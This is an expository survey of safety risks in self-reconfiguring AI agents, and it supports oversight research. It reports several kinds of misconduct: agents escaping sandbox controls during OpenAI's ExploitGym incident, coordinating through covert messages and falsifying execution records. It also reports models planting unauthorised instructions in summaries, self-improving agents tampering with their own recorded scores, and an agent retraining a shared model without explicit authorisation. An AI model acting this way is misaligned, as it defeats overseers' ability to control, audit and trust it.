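Before releasing an agent, a developer usually tests whether it refuses harmful requests and keeps to its task. Each test estimates how often one model acts unsafely in the configuration it has at the time. An agent that reconfigures itself will also run in configurations that nobody has tested.

An agent that can change its own configuration has too many possible configurations to test them all. ToolSelf's pool has only six tools, and each toolbox holds two to five of them, which allows 56 different toolboxes. A pool of 30 tools would allow more than 174,000, and sub-goals and notes can vary without limit. The value of the original test therefore depends on what was keeping the agent safe. Habits trained into the weights should mostly carry over to a new configuration, but safe behaviour that depends on the prompt, the tools or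 the checks around the model can disappear when those change.

### One evaluation under two harnesses

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had run it without the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" under ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

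If the surroundings can make that much difference, a safety result from one harness is weak evidence about another. But the figure itself calls for caution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and gives different details. It names the harness of its coding agent Codex instead of ChatGPT's, and puts the tendency at under 1% of the baseline, which used the lighter, more generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The two accounts may describe different comparisons or the same one.

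The harness and the system prompt also changed together. Codex's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, so a few sentences might account for most of the effect. OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and a fall from 50% to 0.5% would mean something very different from a fall from 1% to 0.01%. Each setup also stayed the same throughout a run, so the comparison shows that safety can differ between two configurations, but not what happens when an agent switches between them during a task.

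If an agent's safety depends mostly on its prompt, letting the agent edit that prompt is risky. An optimiser that shortens the prompt to save tokens could delete the sentences about staying within bounds, and the agent's task scores might even improve.

### Safety after an agent accumulates memory

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had changed their own memory, tools, workflow or model. They call such a change "misevolution" if it makes the agent less safe, which can happen without an attacker.

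In one of their memory tests, Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds, they asked it to write harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

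The strategies came from ordinary bug-fixing. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, and a context full of advice on finishing coding tasks may make a harmful request look like one more task to finish. However, they compared the strategies with an empty memory, so some of the drop could come from adding any long text. Tallam's follow-up experiment left the same possibility open.

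In a second test, the memory itself was misleading. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one medical case, reassuring replies had earned high ratings, and the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memory, but with it, leading models chose the action with the best past ratings in more than 60% of cases, even when this went against the user's or the company's interests.

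Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The table shows averages of their results.

| Type of case | Unsafe without memory (%) | Unsafe with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 |

The sales cases are weaker evidence than the others because the models often gave unsafe answers there even without memory. Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe answers without memory, perhaps because people checked their judge model's verdicts. The customer-service result is much clearer. Ten of the 11 models went from giving almost no unsafe answers to giving them at least 90% of the time. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave none in 40 cases. With so few cases, its true rate could still be several per cent, but such a large increase is evidently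 not inevitable.

Researchers wrote these histories, so the percentages measure how an agent acts on a misleading memory, not how often agents acquire one. Shao and colleagues also let one agent build its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations, testing it on ten queries after every ten conversations. The tests found nothing wrong through the 50th conversation, but by the 60th the agent's safety had collapsed. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds bring good ratings.

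*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 108 questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 tasks that require tools. The agent starts with a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries. Many of the misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out a crucial warning. The agent then goes through three related rounds and saves its response after each. In some runs, another model plays a biased user who praises risky shortcuts and complains about safe answers that have drawbacks.

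Most of the unsafe behavior was present in the first round, when Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 77% of the questions and GPT-4o to 89%. Two more rounds without feedback changed these figures by less than three percentage points. Gradual decline was clearer on the tool tasks with a biased user, where DeepSeek-V3.2's unsafe rate rose from 73.5% to 94.0%. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how agents cope with memory that is already contaminated, and to a lesser extent how memory becomes contaminated.

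Research from September 2026 also found that poisoned training tasks can leave lasting unsafe rules in an agent that modifies itself.

### Tools that agents write and tools that they find

An agent that saves a tool may reuse it in a situation where it isn't safe. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save a tool for doing so. It later has to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path that leads outside the intended folder. If the saved tool doesn't check paths, it could overwrite a system file.

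Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. The saved tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Scanning each new tool for flaws would therefore miss nearly half of the failures. Shao and colleagues recommend a second review whenever an agent reuses a tool in a new context, though they didn't test this.

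Liu and colleagues found lower failure rates in newer models, from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. They report a rate of zero before the agents began saving tools, but that result was guaranteed because their measure counts only failures that involve a reused tool. An agent that writes a new script for every job might make many of the same mistakes. When an agent saves a tool, though, one faulty check can affect every later job.

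Agents did much worse with other people's code. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 infected samples, and asked agents to turn these into tools. The most cautious of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the samples, while GPT-4o refused one. When the researchers added a reminder to assess each project's safety and refuse any that seemed unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0%.

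The size of that jump suggests that the model could often recognise the danger but didn't look for it unless told to. Even with the reminder, it accepted about 115 of the 371 infected projects, almost a third. These figures cover only infected projects. An agent can refuse more of those by becoming suspicious of everything, so a full evaluation of the reminder would also include clean projects. Without a reminder, the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested accepted between 82% and 95% of infected projects. For an agent that may search the internet for its own tools, accepting infected projects is a more urgent problem than flaws in the tools it writes.

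### A workflow that picks the most complete answer

An agent can become less safe even if every part of it looks harmless. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways of organising an agent's work, to improve performance on a set of programming problems. The search started from a workflow with a single step, in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. In the best workflow after 20 rounds, the model made three independent attempts and then combined them or chose among them.

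On requests for harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step tended to select the more detailed attempt. In one case, it selected a program with working malicious communication over one that only printed a pretend message.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the final step picks an answer whenever there is one. The whole workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

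0.363³ ≈ 0.048.

That is close to the measured 5.6%, though the match is partly luck, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Retries are so effective on benchmarks because they give an agent more chances to succeed, but they also give it more chances to comply with a request it should refuse.

Telling the final step to pay attention to safety raised refusals to only 13.1%. Shao and colleagues also tried reminders on the memory problems. SE-Agent's refusals recovered from 54.4% to 66.9% when it was told to treat memories as references instead of rules, and the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Every reminder they tried helped, but none came close to removing the problem.

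### When the agent replaces its own model

The changes described so far don't alter the model's weights, but Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained themselves. In Absolute-Zero, for example, a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. Every model they examined became less safe after self-training, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two longer runs, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent called SEAgent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Further safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

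In those systems, researchers had set up the training. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the security research company Irregular, describes an agent that decided to train a model without being told to.

Irregular used two copies of the same open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and change. One copy powered a coding agent. The other powered an application that translated plain requests into kelp, a query language Irregular invented for the experiment. Because no model had been trained on kelp, the application scored 0% on held-out queries. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, the evaluation and training tools, and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model.

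The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the errors. It fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on new examples, and deployed the new version. The application and every future copy of the coding agent then used the new model.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when they could clearly fix the problem in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at carrying out the whole update than at proposing it, so for now an agent's skill may limit this behaviour as much as its judgement does.

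Irregular demonstrated two ways that retraining a shared model can cause harm. In one demonstration, the retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In the other, retraining removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that ran on the model. The demonstrations show that such damage is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary maintenance.

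Suppose the billing agent and the company's customer-service chat run on the same model. The agent retrains the model on past billing disputes to recognise duplicate charges. The chat might then reveal one customer's dispute to another, even though nobody has changed the chat's prompt, tools or code.

Replacing the model is the most extreme kind of reconfiguration. When an agent changes only its tools or notes, it moves from r(M, C₀) to r(M, C₁), and the unchanged model M gives some reason to expect similar behaviour. When it also replaces the model, it moves to r(M′, C₁), and that reason no longer applies. Restoring the old prompt and tools does not bring back the original agent unless someone has also kept the old weights. If the agent's reviewer runs on the same model, changing the model changes the reviewer too.

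The rule against widening authority wouldn't have prevented it, because the agent already had every permission it used. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one can each be a legitimate engineering step, but together they can make a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. It recommends deciding explicitly whether the agent's job includes changing the model, and evaluating and approving any new model before it is deployed.

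*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its own weights, and tests whether the model can repair a damaged copy of itself.

### Thinner evidence on changes within one run

Nearly all of these experiments concern lasting changes, such as a saved memory, a stored tool or a retrained model, whereas most changes in ToolSelf and AOrchestra last only until the task ends.

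Some of the results should still apply, because the memory experiments changed only the text in the context, not the weights. If a ToolSelf agent writes a misleading note in stage 2, it will read that note in stage 3 much as SE-Agent read its saved strategies. But a bad habit has less time to develop over six stages than over 60 conversations with customers, and no researcher has to decide which notes to delete afterwards.

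The most direct evidence comes from the July incident. OpenAI found that agents working on separate tasks had improvised a way to leave each other messages, and that some took on new goals from what they read. One agent had noted that its instructions didn't cover attacks on outside systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Its sub-goal and knowledge, which are both part of an agent's configuration in ToolSelf, had changed, but its weights had not. Other agents read similar messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in.

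This was an incident, not an experiment, so OpenAI didn't compare these agents with otherwise identical ones that never saw the messages. Some of the agents also ran on a research model whose training had included a period when agents could leave each other such messages, so part of the behaviour may have come from the model's weights rather than from the messages.

How much effort an agent may spend also appears to matter. OpenAI reports that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the exchange of messages. Some allowances were far above those in its products. An orchestrator that responds to a failed attempt by ordering more effort could therefore raise the risk as well as the chance of success, particularly if the task is impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks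 the agents discussed with each other.

Summaries are a third way an agent can affect its own later behaviour. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries used to continue a long task after a context reset. ToolSelf passes the same kind of summary from one stage to the next, and the summary is written solely by the agent that benefits from it.

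Researchers could run a fairly simple controlled test by putting the same harmful request or tempting shortcut into the first stage of some runs and the sixth stage of others. They could then compare the results with those from an agent whose configuration stays fixed over an equally long history, to separate the effect of reconfiguration from the effect of task length.

### Changes that make an agent safer

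Reconfiguration can also improve safety. If the production harness in OpenAI's comparison really makes attacks a hundred times rarer, moving an agent into it is one of the most effective safety measures available. An agent can drop tools it no longer needs, and a harness can add a reviewer when the work becomes riskier. OpenAI ran Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that examines tool calls requiring elevated permissions, on records from the July incident. These preliminary tests indicate that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

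MemEvoBench is a more systematic example. Xie and colleagues first added safety instructions to the prompt, then also gave the agent a tool for correcting its memory. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in the third round, without a biased user.

| Model | Questions: no defence (%) | Instructions | Instructions and tool | Tool tasks: no defence (%) | Instructions | Instructions and tool |
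|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.8 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 79.6 | 61.1 | 25.9 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.9 | 45.4 | 16.7 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 52.0 | 34.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 91.6 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

When answering questions, some models gave far fewer unsafe answers after one tool was added, a much larger improvement than instructions achieved. Qwen3-235B's unsafe answers fell by more than three quarters. On tool tasks, the same defence helped little, and it didn't help Llama at all. The misleading entries in the tool tasks are records of whole procedures that appeared to succeed, and a habit of working may be harder to correct than a misleading fact.

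Removing tools also has limits as a safety measure. Betser and colleagues had good results from withholding risky tools. But OpenAI found that during training, its models probed their surroundings particularly often when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or broken. Those models had earned rewards for finding ways around such obstacles, so other models may react differently. An agent that loses a tool still needs an acceptable way to report that it can't finish the job.

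Agents do not always become less safe when they rewrite themselves freely. Liu and colleagues studied OpenClaw agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and changed their own core configuration in response to what they read there. They examined whether these changes affected the agents' resistance to attacks, and cautiously concluded that the changes may not make agents less safe.

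Whether safety improves or declines seems to depend largely on how changes are selected. AFlow kept workflows that solved more programming problems, and the customer-service agent learned from ratings. Neither process rewarded safety, so a change that reduced it could still be kept. A gate could include harmful requests among the cases it replays after each change. Even 20 requests would usually expose a decline like SE-Agent's, from refusing 99.4% of harmful requests to refusing 54.4%, because the expected number of refusals would fall from about 20 to about 11. Detecting a decline of two or three percentage points would take hundreds of requests, and a test of refusals would not show whether a model had memorised a customer's details.

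## Can anyone reconstruct what changed and who allowed it?

A series of reasonable changes can remove most of an agent's supervision. Suppose the billing agent's check against the ledger fails every night because of rounding, so the agent edits the check to ignore gaps of less than $5. The following week, an engineer gives the agent write access to delete duplicate charges. The agent asks for approval so often that the engineer turns off approval requests for that tool. Someone who saw only one of these changes might well allow it. But the agent can now delete a genuine $4 charge without asking anyone, and the ledger check will ignore the missing $4.

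Gertler and colleagues call this pattern progressive envelope degradation, where the envelope is the set of limits that a harness places around a model. To spot it, someone needs a record of changes to compare over time. A log of tool calls would show which charges the agent deleted, but not when it gained the power to delete them, who agreed to that, or what the ledger check looked like before.

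### Eight components and five records

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components to make changes comparable across products. They include a component only if it appears in many systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly affect the agent's capability, safety, cost or ease of auditing.

| Component | What it controls | In the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
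| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides the task, orders its steps and stops | Find the first bad night, then look for the cause |
| Context and memory | What the model sees, and what the harness keeps between turns or sessions | Log lines, query results and notes |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist, and how the model's output becomes an action | Log search and database queries |
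| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | "Compare the total with the ledger before reporting" |
| Sandboxing | Which files, networks and processes the agent's code can reach | The billing server, but not the internet |
| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden | Reading is automatic; deleting needs an engineer |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the work, and records for diagnosing faults | The ledger check and the log of queries |
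| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and time limits | Stop after two hours; resume from saved notes |

Components that look alike, such as an agent's instructions and its query results, can fail separately. The agent may stall because nobody wrote down how the company handles refunds, or go wrong because its query results are a day old. If a record labels both "input", an engineer can't tell which one failed.

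The three changes that weakened supervision of the billing agent all concern verification or permissions, which ToolSelf's five settings leave out.

Most of the evidence for the eight components comes from coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat their use elsewhere as a hypothesis. They propose five records of these components:

- The release record identifies the version the developer shipped, the model it runs and the state of each component.
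- The list of changeable parts sets out what may change, what may not, who can authorise a change and what enforces the limits.
- The run-start record captures the configuration in force when a task begins.
- The record of material changes covers what happens to that configuration during the task.
- The run-end record captures the final configuration, the outcome and any files the company has kept.

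The release record and the list of changeable parts only need to be written once per version, while the other three are specific to each run. Even an agent with a fixed configuration needs a run-start record if the company has changed the developer's defaults.

A change is material if it alters any of the eight components, the model, or the ability to keep and undo changes. Ordinary tool calls and model outputs don't count, so the record can stay short. The trained ToolSelf agent, for example, reconfigured itself an average of only 5.7 times per GAIA task.

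When an engineer gives the billing agent write access under a narrower grant, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Billing investigation of 12 March, change 3 |
| Component | Permission model |
| Old value | Database account can read the billing tables |
| New value | Database account can also delete 14 listed charges |
| Requested by | The inner agent |
| Reason | The 14 charges appear twice |
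| Authorised by | The on-call engineer, under a new grant |
| In effect | 02:50 to 03:10 |
| Reversal | Account returned to read-only at 03:10; backup of the deleted charges kept |
| Independent check | The database's own permission list agreed at 02:51 and 03:11 |

Gertler and colleagues ask for a record of the old and new values, who requested the change, who authorised it, when it was in effect and any reversal. They don't list the reason for the change, although an investigator would probably want it. The requester and the authoriser have separate fields, so if the same agent appears in both, the company knows that nobody else approved the change.

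The values also need to identify exact versions. In what security researchers call a rug-pull attack, a tool changes after a company has vetted it, but its name in the toolbox stays the same and the company still trusts it. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, would reveal the change, but the company must also keep the file to know what the tool did.

### Who keeps the record

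Gertler and colleagues used public documentation to draw up an example for Claude Code 2.0, released in September 2025. They could fill in the release record and the list of changeable parts, which include the standing instructions, tool configuration, choice of model, permission rules and sandbox settings. Changes to these parts are subject to the authority of the user or the organisation.

That version of Claude Code did not produce the run-start, material-change or run-end records. An investigator could partly reconstruct them from file differences, session logs and permission events, but would have no single list of each change's requester, authorisation, duration and reversal. Claude Code has since passed version 2.1.267, and later releases may record more.

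An agent that can turn off an approval request can also leave that change out of any record it controls. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the harness to keep a log that the agent can't edit and that allows additions but no deletions. The log should start by identifying the recorder and the initial configuration, and its entries should be numbered so that a missing one leaves a gap. Even then, the recorder may have missed a change, or an entry may not match what the agent did. During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents falsified some execution records, so auditors need to compare logs with evidence from outside the agents' control.

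In the billing case, the database has its own list of who can delete what. If the agent's record shows a read-only account but the database shows write access, the company can find the problem without trusting the agent. Some components are harder to observe independently, and Gertler and colleagues propose that developers declare which ones.

Developers may resist publishing these details because a harness can contain valuable design work. Gertler and colleagues think public records could leave out source code and private prompts, as long as authorised auditors can see them. They expect pressure to disclose to come from leaderboards that require it for entry and from large buyers that put it in their contracts. Software suppliers already publish partial lists of the components in their products, known as software bills of materials, which suggests that incomplete disclosure can still be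 useful.

Other formats already record some of this information. HarnessCard describes a harness once, at publication. Rollout cards, designed for agent research, include a running list of changes that shows who or what made each one, the old and new values, and any reversal. Gertler and colleagues suggest that their own fields could be added to either format.

### What an auditor would get from ToolSelf

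A ToolSelf agent writes a summary, a proposed sub-goal and a reason before each reconfiguration. An operator who saved these with each configuration would have a timeline of the agent's goals and tools, with a stated reason for every change. The agent gives its reason before the next stage runs, so it can't tailor the reason to the result.

In the astronaut example, an auditor could read why the agent switched from the file editor to the command line. The agent's sub-goals don't explain the switch, and many logs would not include the reason for it.

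But the timeline wouldn't show who allowed the change, because ToolSelf has no approval step. An auditor would also have to look elsewhere for the permissions and sandbox limits in force.

The summary is also the agent's own account of its work. If the agent forgets a failed search or describes a guess as a confirmed fact, the summary will contain the same error. The stated reason for a change has a similar weakness, because ToolSelf doesn't test whether that reason led the model to make the change. If the operator also saved the raw tool calls and results, an auditor could check, for instance, whether a page the agent claims to have read ever loaded.

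AOrchestra would leave a somewhat better trail, because a separate model summarises each inner agent's work. In the museum example, the final answer was right, but an auditor could still see that the wrong catalogue numbers first appeared in the orchestrator's brief and not in any search result. The summary can leave things out, so auditors still need the raw record.

### Finding tampering in an agent's changes to itself

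Systems that rewrite their own code can leave fuller evidence, because software can save the exact lines that changed in each round. But somebody has to read those lines. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a change in which most of the edits are harmless, but two lines replace the agent's measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

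They call this harness tampering, meaning a change that improves the recorded result or breaks an integrity rule without making the agent more capable. They classify each case by the stage where it occurs and the obligation it breaks. The stages are execution (running a version of the agent), evaluation (scoring it), selection (deciding which version to keep), recording, and propagation (passing material to later rounds). The table lists the seven obligations, with invented breaches from the billing case.

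| Obligation | What it requires | A breach in the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | The score counts finished reports instead of correct ones |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The agent scores 70% and the program saves 100% |
| Procedural integrity | An edit respects the procedure for a calculation or decision | A new version skips one of two required test runs |
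| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions stay within the permitted limits | The agent reads the answers to hidden tests |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their required contents | The agent overwrites the approved ledger check |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the right version and run | An old version's score appears under a new name |
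| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | Failed jobs disappear from the average |

The two-line edit breaks representational fidelity during recording. These labels apply regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit raised its score, so tampering can include honest bookkeeping mistakes as well as cheating.

Real edits don't come with reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits of their own. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow, and had GPT-5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and appear to have the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. This pairing makes it harder for an auditor to recognise tampering from its location or writing style alone.

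Auditors then judged a marked edit in 1,765 cases and searched a whole change for tampering in 1,801. The false-alarm rate below is the share of planted harmless edits they flagged during these searches.

| Auditor | Marked edits judged correctly (%) | Tampering found in search (%) | False alarms (%) | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 9.4 | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 74.9 | 6.3 | $8 |
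| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1 | 79.0 | 6.2 | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6 | 59.8 | 3.2 | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 7.4 | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 | $15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.7 | 48.2 | 35.2 | $4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 53.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 | $4 |

Random guessing gets about half of the marked edits right. The best models do far better, although a GPT model wrote the planted edits, which may have given the other GPT models an advantage. Claude Opus 5 comes from a different developer and did about as well, so that advantage can't fully explain the results. Training mostly made the small Qwen model more likely to flag any edit. It found more of the tampering, but it also flagged four fifths of the harmless edits.

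Wang and colleagues then used Luna, largely because of its low cost, to audit published runs of five systems. One of these, ADAS, searches for new agent designs written as code. Another, ScientistOne, is an automated research system. It doesn't evolve its own harness, but its agents can edit their workspace and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding (%) | Findings per iteration |
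|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6 | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6 | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1 | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6 | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3 | 0.18 |

### How many of the findings are real

A finding means only that Luna flagged an edit. How often it is right depends on how common tampering is. Suppose that 5% of edits are tampering. Out of 1,000 edits, Luna would flag about 37 of the 50 that are tampering and about 60 of the 950 that aren't. The share of correct flags would be

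(0.05 × 0.749) / (0.05 × 0.749 + 0.95 × 0.063) ≈ 0.38.

So about 38% of the flags would be right. If 30% of edits were tampering, 84% would be.

The published rates are harder to interpret because they count iterations, and one iteration can contain many edits. Suppose each iteration has ten edits and Luna judges them independently. Even with no tampering at all, the share of iterations with at least one flag would be

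1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

If 5% of the edits were tampering, Luna would flag 64% of iterations, but only 40% would contain any tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 63.1% flag rate could come from a much lower rate of actual tampering. The ranking of the systems may also partly reflect how large their changes are. AFlow's 0.18 findings per iteration is about what three harmless edits would produce.

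These calculations assume that Luna's error rates are the same on real edits as on planted ones, which may be wrong. The planted harmless edits are in the places where tampering would occur, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, and real cases could be harder or easier to spot. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the published rates count every finding.

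Tampering does occur, and Wang and colleagues modeled the planted edits on real examples they had identified by hand. The 18.3% to 84.6% range is best read as the share of iterations that need a closer look.

Luna was less reliable at classifying tampering than at finding it. It named the correct place for 40% of the planted tampering and the correct obligation for 46%, counting missed cases as wrong. These errors weaken the evidence that the kind of tampering varies by system. Luna put 59% of the Hyperagents findings in evaluation and 42% of the ADAS findings in execution, but some of them probably belong elsewhere.

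In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits that Luna flagged in the first ten rounds were still active in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A reviewer who read only the latest change would miss the older ones, so an audit has to trace the agent's whole ancestry.

Cheap auditing is still useful as a first pass. Luna's search cost less than half a cent per change, and a stronger model or a person could then examine what it flagged. In the 5% example, the reviewer would check about 97 of every 1,000 edits instead of all of them, but would miss about 13 cases of tampering.

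### EU rules on documentation, logs and oversight

EU law will soon require some of these records. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for specified uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III). An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that investigates a billing report probably would not.

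The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what this documentation must contain, including the system's version, design, tests, cybersecurity measures and any changes planned in advance. The documentation must also describe relevant changes the provider makes during the system's lifetime. This wording fits a developer releasing an update better than an agent rewriting its own instructions during a task.

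High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the rule, explains that the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. But the appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the times of use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This is fairly close to a record of who allowed something, but it covers the system's results, not changes to its configuration.

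The Act also requires human oversight. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help people interpret its output. A company could include approval of reconfigurations among these measures, but Annex IV doesn't specifically require it.

### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* then requires a new assessment, even if the same company keeps using the system.

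Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed them, and gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment.

A provider therefore has a reason to describe an agent's possible changes before release. ToolSelf's pool allows only 56 toolboxes, so a provider could list and test each one. A provider can't do this for an agent that writes its own tools, because those tools don't exist before release. It might instead document the limits on how the agent can write and use tools, but the Act does not settle how specific that description must be.

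*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broader definition allows more later changes, provided they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the same company can plan a change, assess it and conclude that no new assessment is necessary.

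CERRE lists changes that may affect compliance, such as added tools, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts, altered safeguards and different arrangements for human oversight. Agents that reconfigure themselves make several of these changes routinely. But not every such change is substantial, and the boundary is unclear. In one of CERRE's examples, a company lowers the shortlist cut-off in its hiring software's settings, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

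A gradual weakening of controls is especially difficult to judge. The definition refers to "a change" and has no rule for adding up several small ones. CERRE describes a similar problem with four connected hospital systems. One, which estimates surgical risk, gets a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Two others use its scores to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarms, and they may now receive scores outside the range their developers tested. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination may have become less safe.

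A general-purpose agent may have no initial assessment to compare against. An office assistant with tools and planning abilities could start ranking job applicants even though nobody deployed it for hiring. CERRE finds the Act poorly suited to these cases because its rules on changes of purpose assume that a person or company decided on the change. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps classify the agent but doesn't settle who is responsible when the agent chose the actions itself.

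### When the rules apply, and what they leave out

These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the products in Annex I. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the compliance problems that led to the amendments partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

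By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE wrote in June.

These rules will apply to most high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. If an agent rewrites itself, the company may need a record of the changes to know whether the law applies. The provision doesn't specify whether a change made by the agent counts. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

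Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to provide documentation for covered automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions. Gertler and colleagues also cite South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53, which set transparency or reporting duties for the systems and companies they cover.

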